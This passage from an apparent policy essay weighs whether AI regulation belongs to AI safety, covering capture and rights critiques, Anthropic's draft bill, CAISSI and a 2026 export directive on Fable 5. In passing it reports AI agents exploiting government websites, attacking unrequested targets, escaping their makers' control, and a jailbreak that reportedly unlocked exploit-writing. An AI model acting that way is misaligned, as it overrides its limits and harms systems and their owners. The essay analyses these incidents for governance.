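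Dhar and Sedoc's evidence comes from DBOT, a group of AI agents they built to value companies the way their colleague Aswath Damodaran does. Damodaran gives the same answer each time if he is asked to value a company several times in a day and has no new information. DBOT's answers vary, and only about two-thirds of them fall within roughly 7% of the average. Dhar and Sedoc worked hard to reduce the variation but could not eliminate it. New models also behaved unexpectedly. OpenAI's latest model, which was supposed to flatter users less, also gave gloomier assessments of financial markets.

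The acceptable amount of variation depends on the use. People may welcome variation from a program that designs houses, but not from one that gives mental health advice. Dhar and Sedoc suggest that financial applications might have to disclose their expected variation, and that companion chatbots might have to verify users' ages and detect when someone is at risk. They offer finance as a model because banks set up compliance departments as customer protection laws and guidelines grew.

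DBOT is a single system, and its consistency is little evidence that it is right, since a program that always valued companies at twice their worth would also be consistent. Limits on use also do not address every danger. Dhar and Sedoc open with a report from Anthropic that some of its agents had exploited flaws in government websites. That harm arose from how the agents behaved, so a rule about what people may use agents for might not have prevented it. The essay is also wrong that AI companies have "no regulations to comply with at the moment", because the EU's AI Act already imposes duties on them.

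Even so, Dhar and Sedoc give a good reason not to postpone regulation until engineers can guarantee safe behaviour. A regulator can allow an unpredictable system in one setting and forbid it in another, provided someone has measured how unpredictable it is. Safety may therefore require law, and people who hold the technical view can accept this without counting law as part of AI safety.

### Whether every AI law becomes a safety law

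One objection to the broad view is that it makes the word "safety" useless. Legislators can describe almost any law as a way of preventing harm, so every AI law might count as a safety measure.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the objection that their definition is trivial, and reply that much work on the ethics and politics of AI has aims other than safety. Questions about power and legitimacy concern who may make decisions for others, and by what right. If an AI system allocated public housing without hurting anyone, citizens could still object that nobody had authorised it. Explaining to loan applicants why an algorithm rejected them may be worthwhile even if it prevents no future mistake. Holding developers accountable can serve justice for people whom AI has already harmed. Work on how AI might help people flourish, for example through new forms of political representation, is not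 safety work either. A law with only these aims would not be a safety law, even on a broad definition.

Even with these exclusions, the category is large. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place questions of power outside AI safety but count research on the private concentration of power and resources as part of it. The two positions are compatible, since one can study the damage a powerful company does separately from whether it has a right to its power. But a competition law could address both, and they allow a single piece of work to belong to more than one field, so their definition leaves a large overlap. Some critics have the opposite worry, that talk of safety makes AI law too narrow.

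System safety offers a stricter test. A rule belongs in the safety control structure if it controls an identified hazard, someone enforces it, and feedback shows whether it works. A duty to file documents that nobody reads would fail this test. Kroll and colleagues warn that documentation can become one of the "expensive but meaningless rituals" of risk management, and that large amounts of irrelevant paperwork can be worse than none. By this standard, many laws passed in the name of safety would not count as AI safety.

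When legislators vote on a bill, they rarely have evidence of whether it will make AI safer, so it helps to separate a law's purpose from its effect. They can truthfully say that a bill aims at safety before anyone knows whether it will work, but having "safety" in the title doesn't prove that the bill has that aim or will achieve it.

### Research on law and law itself

Researchers have counted governance as part of AI safety since at least 2020. A survey that year by Juric and colleagues divided the field into technical safety, ethics and policy, defining policy as the study of how to set up legal and governance systems for AI. It found no significant amount of such work before 2018. By contrast, *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) described AI safety as largely separate from research on fairness and on how people work with machines. It found that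 the field's interest in society was mostly limited to threats to human survival, although it also noted lively discussion of policy.

The Safety Conception is a test for research projects, so it includes policy research but does not settle whether statutes are part of AI safety. A researcher who compares two licensing schemes makes claims that others can test, and nobody has to obey the findings. A statute, however, binds even people who think it is mistaken, until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. Its authority comes from the procedure by which legislators passed it, whatever the quality of their evidence. Legislators must also consider costs, liberty and trade, so a study showing that licensing would prevent harm does not by itself show that they should adopt it.

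American aviation assigns investigation and regulation to separate agencies. The NTSB's investigators work on safety as much as the FAA's inspectors do, but only the FAA has legal power over manufacturers.

If a parliament enacts a researcher's licensing scheme for AI, the scheme may help keep people safe, but it will also be an exercise of public power. Even if the researcher corrects a mistake in the scheme by publishing a new paper, AI companies must keep obeying the law until parliament changes it.

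## The view that safety is the wrong basis for AI law

A safety law uses public power, so people also argue about whether safety is a good reason to use that power. Two groups with opposite aims doubt that it is. Rights critics want law to do more than prevent accidents and catastrophes, and argue that talk of safety turns questions about rights, work and power into technical ones. Capture critics think companies and activists use talk of safety to justify control over AI, and fear regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

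### How safety narrows the questions

In 2023 Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI models. Major AI companies were reportedly spending heavily on safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which dealt with harms from existing products. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) judged the technical agenda of AI safety "inadequate to address critical questions". They argued that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI.

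It matters who defines safety because those people also decide which problems come first. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues study AI safety as a community with its own ideas about what counts as knowledge. They trace its origins to effective altruism and concern about existential risk. They say its ideas develop and spread through online community-building (including careers advice and web forums), forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. A student could meet the same list of important problems in all four, and later repeat it to a legislator who asks for expert advice. However, other scientific fields also spread their ideas through papers and prizes, so although this history explains why safety researchers agree with one another, it does not show that they are wrong.

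Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, thinks politicians limit the available remedies when they group AI's harms under the word "safety". In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, gave a speech that treated both threats to humanity and threats to individuals and communities as matters of AI safety. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, calls this smart politics because it brought together people who worry about extinction and people who worry about discrimination. But officials in charge of safety write standards, require reports and order audits, and those measures do not address the surveillance and the loss of worker power that, in Chen's view, make AI profitable.

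Chen supports this with an example from the history of American policing, taken from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and described its aim as securing a right to safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that the phrase made lawful violence, such as police violence, look legitimate. Reformers turned to modernising police forces, and many later activists could ask only whether officials had followed the proper procedure in each case. Chen fears that critics of AI will likewise end up checking how well companies administer their systems, unable to challenge the systems themselves.

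The example shows that safety language can narrow a reform, but not that reformers would have achieved more without it. Chen also writes that AI should of course be safe, and he praises the people who make it safe.

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) explains safety's wide appeal by calling it a "boundary object", something that several communities can work on together because each understands it in its own way. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* counted discrimination as a safety problem, while California's SB 1047 dealt mainly with mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Wang therefore wants people to ask whose safety a law protects. Harris had asked a similar question, "is that not existential for her?", about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes.

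### Harm from a model that passes its tests

Wang gives hiring as one example of how AI can cause harm while working normally. Suppose an employer uses a language model to choose 100 people to interview from 500 male and 500 female applicants. The model has passed every test for dangerous knowledge, hacking and resistance to human control. But it has learned from the employer's records that past managers preferred people with unbroken careers, so it marks down anyone who took several years off to raise children. It selects 70 men and 30 women, which is 14% of the men and 6% of the women, although nobody has attacked the model and it has done what the employer asked.

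A law against catastrophes would not help the rejected women. A broader safety law could, because losing a fair chance at a job counts as a harm under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception. An auditor could find the problem by comparing the two percentages. Lazar seems to want a wider idea of safety rather than a different basis for law. After a workshop he helped organise at Stanford, he and other participants planned further events to build a field of "sociotechnical AI safety". The reading list in Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* also places this work within a long tradition of safety engineering.

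The broad definition covers bias more easily than it covers a complaint about not being consulted. Suppose the employer corrects the bias, then buys software that records every pause in its employees' work. The software is accurate, treats men and women alike and keeps its data secure. An auditor could approve it, and the approval would make it harder for employees to object, even though their complaint is that nobody asked them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves place questions about who may decide for others outside AI safety.

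Rights also work differently from safety standards. Wang notes that conventional safety science tries to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Someone must then decide how much risk is acceptable, and the people exposed to it may disagree. An employee with a legal right to refuse monitoring does not have to prove that the monitoring is dangerous. This is the best reason for the stronger employment laws that Wang recommends, and it would apply even if safety researchers solved every problem they study.

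This is a reason to have other laws as well as safety laws, and a legislature can pass both. Chen's argument also depends on the claim that safety crowds out the other laws, and the evidence for that is mixed. In Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* (2024), the journalist Shakeel Hashim points out that both people concerned with present harms and those concerned with catastrophes supported the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. Hashim considers himself part of the safety community, so he has a reason to stress the agreement. But the AI Act does contain what each side wanted, since it bans some uses of AI outright and regulates the most advanced models.

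### David Sacks's accusation

Capture critics also ask who defines safety, but they worry that whoever does will gain too much control. Their best-known spokesman is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's "AI czar" until March 2026 and still leads the president's council of science advisers. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Clark said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

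The dispute grew sharper in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and now Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that models are improving faster than researchers can make them safe, partly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. He proposes three steps:

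- Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like that of its employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second is legally awkward because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination will need government support.

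Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down whenever they liked. He told them to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator that Amodei had named as an example.

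Under product liability, people injured by a defective product can sue its maker. The cost to a company depends on how much harm its products do, so a startup with a harmless product pays little. An approval process, by contrast, costs money before anyone knows whether the product is harmful. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 European rules will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will not have to prove carelessness. The EU uses liability alongside regulation, since it also has the AI Act.

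Liability is weakest against the largest dangers. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few companies could pay compensation on that scale, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter them less than the size of the harm suggests. Sacks thinks such fears are exaggerated, and told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that "this is becoming a panic". Much of his disagreement with Amodei is about the size of the danger. A modest loss of competition may be worth accepting if the danger is as large as Amodei believes, but not if the danger is small.

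### How capture would work

Rules can favour large companies even when they apply equally to everyone. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), by the conservative columnist Erick Erickson in The Patriot Post, briefly explains how. Erickson says that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column, so it is a poor source for facts about the company, but readers can still judge its reasoning.

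Fixed costs are the simplest mechanism. Suppose every developer must pay $5 million a year for an audit. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but 25% for a startup that brings in $20 million. The large company might gain from the rule despite the expense, because some of its rivals would close or never start.

Legislators can exempt small companies. Amodei has pointed out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. An essay in Lawfare replies that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them, and that lawmakers should consider developers' experience as well as a bill's text. For example, a large developer could write its own legal duties into its contract with a startup that supplies it.

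An exemption also depends on where lawmakers draw the line. In October 2026 Sacks criticised a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would treat a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". As computing gets cheaper, more small companies can afford to train models above a fixed threshold. A threshold based on revenue does not have this problem, but it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Biden's 2023 order had used a computing threshold ten times as high, and Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* (2023) reports that critics called even that one arbitrary.

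Licensing gives existing companies a different advantage. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that frontier models should have to pass technical tests and audits, as aircraft do, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail. An agency with this power would need people who know what a good test looks like, and those people often work for or with the leading developers. The developers' existing procedures could then become the standard everyone else has to copy. Erickson's example of a captured agency is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which he says approved no new major airline in 40 years. The comparison is imperfect because the board decided which airlines could fly which routes, while Amodei's model is the FAA, which judges aircraft on their safety.

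Companies can also capture their inspectors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, examines Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators desks at AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that the money to match staff pay would probably come from the company's investors. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

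Safety rules could most heavily burden developers of open models. These developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download the model, change it and run it. They cannot obey an order to withdraw the model, as a company that keeps its model on its own computers can, because thousands of copies may already exist. A law that allowed such orders would therefore give developers a reason to keep their models closed, even if no legislator intended this.

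Sacks made a related accusation in July 2026. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his claim that restrictions on open models would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. He noted that two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had built on the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5. That argument was mainly about whether Chinese developers had stolen intellectual property. It is therefore better evidence that Sacks suspects Anthropic of disliking competition than that safety is the pretext.

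### Petti's argument about concentration

Matthew Petti, a journalist at the libertarian magazine *Reason*, fears the same result but attributes it to sincere belief rather than bad faith. In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (2026), he argues that many AI researchers and the activists who criticise them share an "almost religious belief" that superintelligence will soon supplant humanity, and that this belief leads them to favour keeping AI in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly".

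Petti thinks people would be less safe if governments banned uncontrolled research. The public would know less about what AI can do and would lose access to the technology it needs to defend itself against harmful uses. A hospital's security staff, for instance, might want to run a capable model on their own computers to find weaknesses before criminals do. If only a few companies had such models, the hospital would need their permission and have to pay whatever they charged.

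Petti uses *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by several well-known members of the safety community, as an example of where the movement's ideas lead. Even in the happier scenario, the US government brings the AI companies together under presidential control, and a benevolent AI ends up running a world government. Petti reasonably finds this alarming, but the scenario is not a legislative proposal. Amodei's proposals would leave the companies separate, and state laws such as SB 53 create no monopoly. Petti's argument applies best to proposals that would forbid research outside a few approved laboratories.

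Whether open access helps defenders more than attackers is partly an empirical question. The hospital's staff can use an open model to find a weakness, but so can a criminal, and the staff still have to fix it. For biological weapons the balance may be worse for defenders, because a laboratory cannot produce a vaccine as quickly as a software company can publish an update. Petti's case is therefore stronger for some dangers than for others, and a rule restricting every open model would not account for this difference.

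### Ng's case for "responsible AI"

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his online machine learning courses, objects to the term "AI safety". He explained why in a February 2025 letter, *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, written the week Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Ng compares the term to "laptop safety". People can do good or bad things with a laptop, but nobody calls the laptop itself safe or unsafe. He says AI should not be called safe or unsafe either, because it is a general-purpose technology.

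Ng still wants to "stamp out" harmful applications, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent, unsafe medical diagnoses and addictive products. He thinks "responsible AI" is a better name for this work because it reminds people that they are responsible for what they build and how they use it. His argument resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's point that people can seldom tell from a model alone whether it will do harm, but his conclusion is about language and policy. He believes the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, slowed European AI development without making anyone safer, though he gives no evidence for this in his letter.

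Ng accepts that some products are unsafe in themselves, such as an aircraft that is likely to have an accident even with a skilled and attentive pilot. Since he wrote, some AI systems have come to look more like that aircraft than like a laptop. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, according to Amodei, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. If a company has to contain its product because it might attack strangers, the product itself is part of the problem, even if, as Ng could answer, OpenAI also used the agents irresponsibly by failing to contain them.

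His approach could also work against the small companies that critics of regulatory capture want to protect. Startups build many of the applications that rely on large developers' models. If the law regulated only applications, a startup selling a diagnostic tool would have to meet the medical rules, while the company that trained the underlying model might have no duties. Regulating uses instead of models could therefore shift compliance costs from large developers to startups.

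### Large developers and the laws they opposed

Large developers have often opposed safety laws, which one would not expect if those laws mainly helped them. Hashim's 2024 article in Transformer describes how OpenAI called for regulation in public but lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. Meta gave policymakers 134 pages of suggestions for rewriting the Act. Industry and trade associations took part in two-thirds of the meetings about AI that members of the European Parliament held in 2023. OpenAI and Meta also opposed SB 1047.

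This record is good evidence against the claim that AI safety law in general is an industry project. It is weaker evidence against industry capture of a particular law, because a company can fight a law and then try to shape whatever it cannot stop. For example, Google reportedly suggested that the EU copy a phrase from Google's own ethics guidelines into its recommendations. Opposition from OpenAI and Meta also does not show what Anthropic wants, since a company that already runs expensive tests may gain from a law that makes its competitors run them.

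Anthropic's warnings might be true even if it would gain from regulation. A firm that sells smoke alarms profits from fire regulations, but fires are still a real danger. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, and Karpf, who distrusts his proposals, believes he is sincere. Sacks also has an interest, as a venture capitalist whose industry profits when startups succeed. If an interest in the outcome were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit his as well as Amodei's. An interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who do not share it and to read the proposed rule closely.

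Anthropic's draft bill gave critics an opportunity to do that. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the version Politico obtained in October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The bill would also override some state AI laws. Anthropic said the draft reflected policies it had advocated openly since June.

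Some of the angriest critics came from the safety movement, which Sacks accuses of serving Anthropic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress. He argues that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model legally than it is now, and that Anthropic's business interests seem to have won. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised to revise the draft.

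Sacks thought the bill would cover too many companies, and Hashim thought it would give the government too little power. Both could be right, because a law can impose paperwork on hundreds of startups and still do little to restrain the company that wrote it. Regulatory capture may produce a weak law as easily as a strict one, particularly if the weak law displaces stricter state laws. Members of the safety movement attacked the bill within days, which is evidence against the idea that the movement simply does what Anthropic wants.

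The draft also supports the rights critics' complaint, because the biased hiring model could reject women in every city in the country without meeting the bill's conditions for blocking it.

### What the critics share and where they part

Rights critics and capture critics both distrust the leading developers' claim to know what safety requires. They also describe the safety movement's origins in similar ways. Petti borrows his account of its beliefs from the philosopher Émile Torres, and Chen likewise describes some of its members as ideologues of effective altruism. Both groups of critics object to special treatment for the companies. Sacks says an antitrust waiver would create a cartel, and Hanley and Rao (2026), who write on monopoly, call the industry's request for one "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

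They disagree about what should replace the developers' version of safety. Karpf wants the government to regulate AI companies more aggressively, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do much more with its existing powers. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation, but not rules designed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks prefers to rely on liability and competition. The two groups also disagree about open models, which Sacks and Petti see as a check on the power of a few companies. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, regards openness as another programme from the same industry.

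Congress could satisfy both groups by refusing the antitrust waiver. If Congress then gave employees a say over the software that monitors them, rights critics would welcome the law even without evidence that it prevented accidents. Capture critics would probably ask how much the law cost startups.

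## How governments draw the line

The names of government AI bodies and measures are a poor guide to what officials can make a company do. Some governments have set up institutes that test AI models but have no power over the companies that make them. Others have passed laws that deal with safety alongside discrimination, copyright or political censorship. The United States had no federal AI safety law in June 2026, but it forced a leading model off the market for more than two weeks that month.

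| Body or measure | What it does | Does it bind developers? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISSI, the federal testing centre | Tests models for national security risks | No | Nobody |
| US: Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release | No | Nobody |
| US: export control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (12–30 June 2026) | Required a licence before any foreign national could use the models | Yes, but only Anthropic | Commerce Department |
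| US: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (September 2026) | Records companies' promises about internal controls and outside audits | No | Nobody |
| California: SB 53 | Requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks | Yes, since January 2026 | State attorney general |
| New York: RAISE Act | Imposes similar duties, with faster reporting of incidents | Yes, from January 2027 | State attorney general |
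| UK: AI Security Institute | Tests models and does research | No | Nobody |
| EU: AI Act | Bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for others and for general-purpose models | Yes, in stages | European Commission and national authorities |
| EU: code of practice, Safety and Security chapter | Describes how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the Act | No, but the duties themselves do | European Commission, through the Act |
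| China: interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Set rules on content, data and assessment for services open to the public | Yes | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators |
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework | Classifies risks and recommends responses | No | Nobody |

### The American testing centre

The federal testing centre has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025, NIST (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

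The latest name follows a September 2026 order in which Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He had complained that "artificial" made the technology sound "fake", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

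The US AI Safety Institute was not a regulator even before it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Under Biden, companies shared information with it voluntarily, as the Associated Press explains in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News. Lutnick described the renamed centre as a place to ask "Is this a safe model?" and then added "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He kept the idea of checking whether models are safe but dropped the word "safety", perhaps because he associated it with regulation.

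In 2026 the AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations that works with NIST, also dropped "safety" from its name and became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said the change reflected "newly expanded goals", including AI innovation and adoption (The National, 2026).

The centre's current work is mostly about AI and national security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include testing models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre also compares American systems with those of adversaries and looks for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models. The list does not mention bias in hiring. It does include representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, so a foreign regulator who asked the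 centre for advice on testing would be consulting staff whose job includes opposing some foreign rules.

Developers give the centre access to their models under voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover pre-release evaluations and other research. The chemical-weapons test described earlier would be at its third stage, voluntary agreement, under this arrangement.

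The Associated Press contrasts this arrangement with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISSI does the equivalent of the crash tests, but it cannot set binding standards and has stopped publishing its research. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. Publication matters more for a body without binding powers than for a regulator, because customers and journalists can pressure a company only if they know what the testers found.

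The centre is also small and unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

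### Voluntary review before release

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 offers developers a more formal way to show new models to the government. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), never uses the word "safety". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack.

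The process begins with classified tests of a model's hacking ability. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together. The partners might include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems before criminals have a similar model.

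The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could join the scheme and offer much less. The tests that determine whether a model is covered measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people make a pathogen could fall outside the scheme, although CAISSI might still test it.

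Officials had considered a system that sounded stricter, and some publicly compared it to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. The FDA must approve new medicines before companies can sell them, but even the May draft ruled out compulsory approval for AI. The draft allowed up to 90 days for government access, and Trump still refused to sign it. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", PBS reported.

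The signed order keeps the disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. This stops officials from using that section to require a licence, but it leaves in place the powers that Congress has given them in other laws.

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final, but did not publish it, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it, as Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, because a detailed benchmark for hacking could help hackers. But without the framework, outsiders cannot tell what a company has agreed to do or whether it has done it.

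### The Fable 5 directive

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence after all before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Fable and Mythos were two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the general public with extra safeguards and Mythos only to selected users.

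Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both versions off for everyone. It described the order that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

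The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Public reports suggest that another American company had warned officials about it. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, says researchers reportedly gained unrestricted access to the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

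Anthropic described the evidence differently. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the demonstration had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company also said that the American government, Britain's institute and private testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before release, and that nobody had found a method that defeated all the safeguards. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check it.

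The directive is hard to classify because it could reasonably fall under safety engineering, cybersecurity or trade law. A jailbreak defeats a safety measure built into a model, but the person who uses one is an attacker, so under Lin and colleagues' distinction the problem belongs to security. The government then responded with a law about exports.

Mayer Brown explains why the legal basis was new. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also relied on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Each step in applying these powers to Fable raised a problem:

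- **The model as an export.** The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. By law, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item.
- **Access as an export.** Most people who use a model never receive a copy of it. They send it requests over the internet. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that using software remotely in this way was not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give it power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought it lacked that power.
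- **Every foreign national.** The rule on military intelligence is tied to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

The government changed course before any court had to settle these questions. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both versions. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not say what had changed. Anthropic might have made the models harder to jailbreak, or officials might have decided that the danger had always been small.

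*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that when access returned, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. These commitments are voluntary, but Anthropic made them just after the government had shown that it could shut down the company's best products in an evening, and while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Other developers could also conclude that they should cooperate. On 26 June a second company released new models to only a small group of partners, at the government's request.

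The directive worked like a licensing law for AI, but the government had published no standard for the model to meet, and the order applied to one company. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". People who oppose AI safety laws because they fear government control have reason to take this seriously, because without such a law, officials alarmed by a model may use whatever other power they have.

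### Self-policing, Congress and "robust" regulation

Trump's next step relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, after reports of AI agents escaping their makers' control, the heads of the largest American technology companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to maintain internal controls that make their systems behave as intended, and to work with outside auditors who check that models do not hack into systems without permission. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. TechSpot notes that the text includes no consequences for a company that breaks it, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the results private. Trump also promised a board to oversee safety but did not say who would sit on it.

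Members of Congress have proposed replacing developers' voluntary promises with legal duties. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would also create federal duties. In November 2026 the Associated Press still described the industry as "largely entrusted to police itself".

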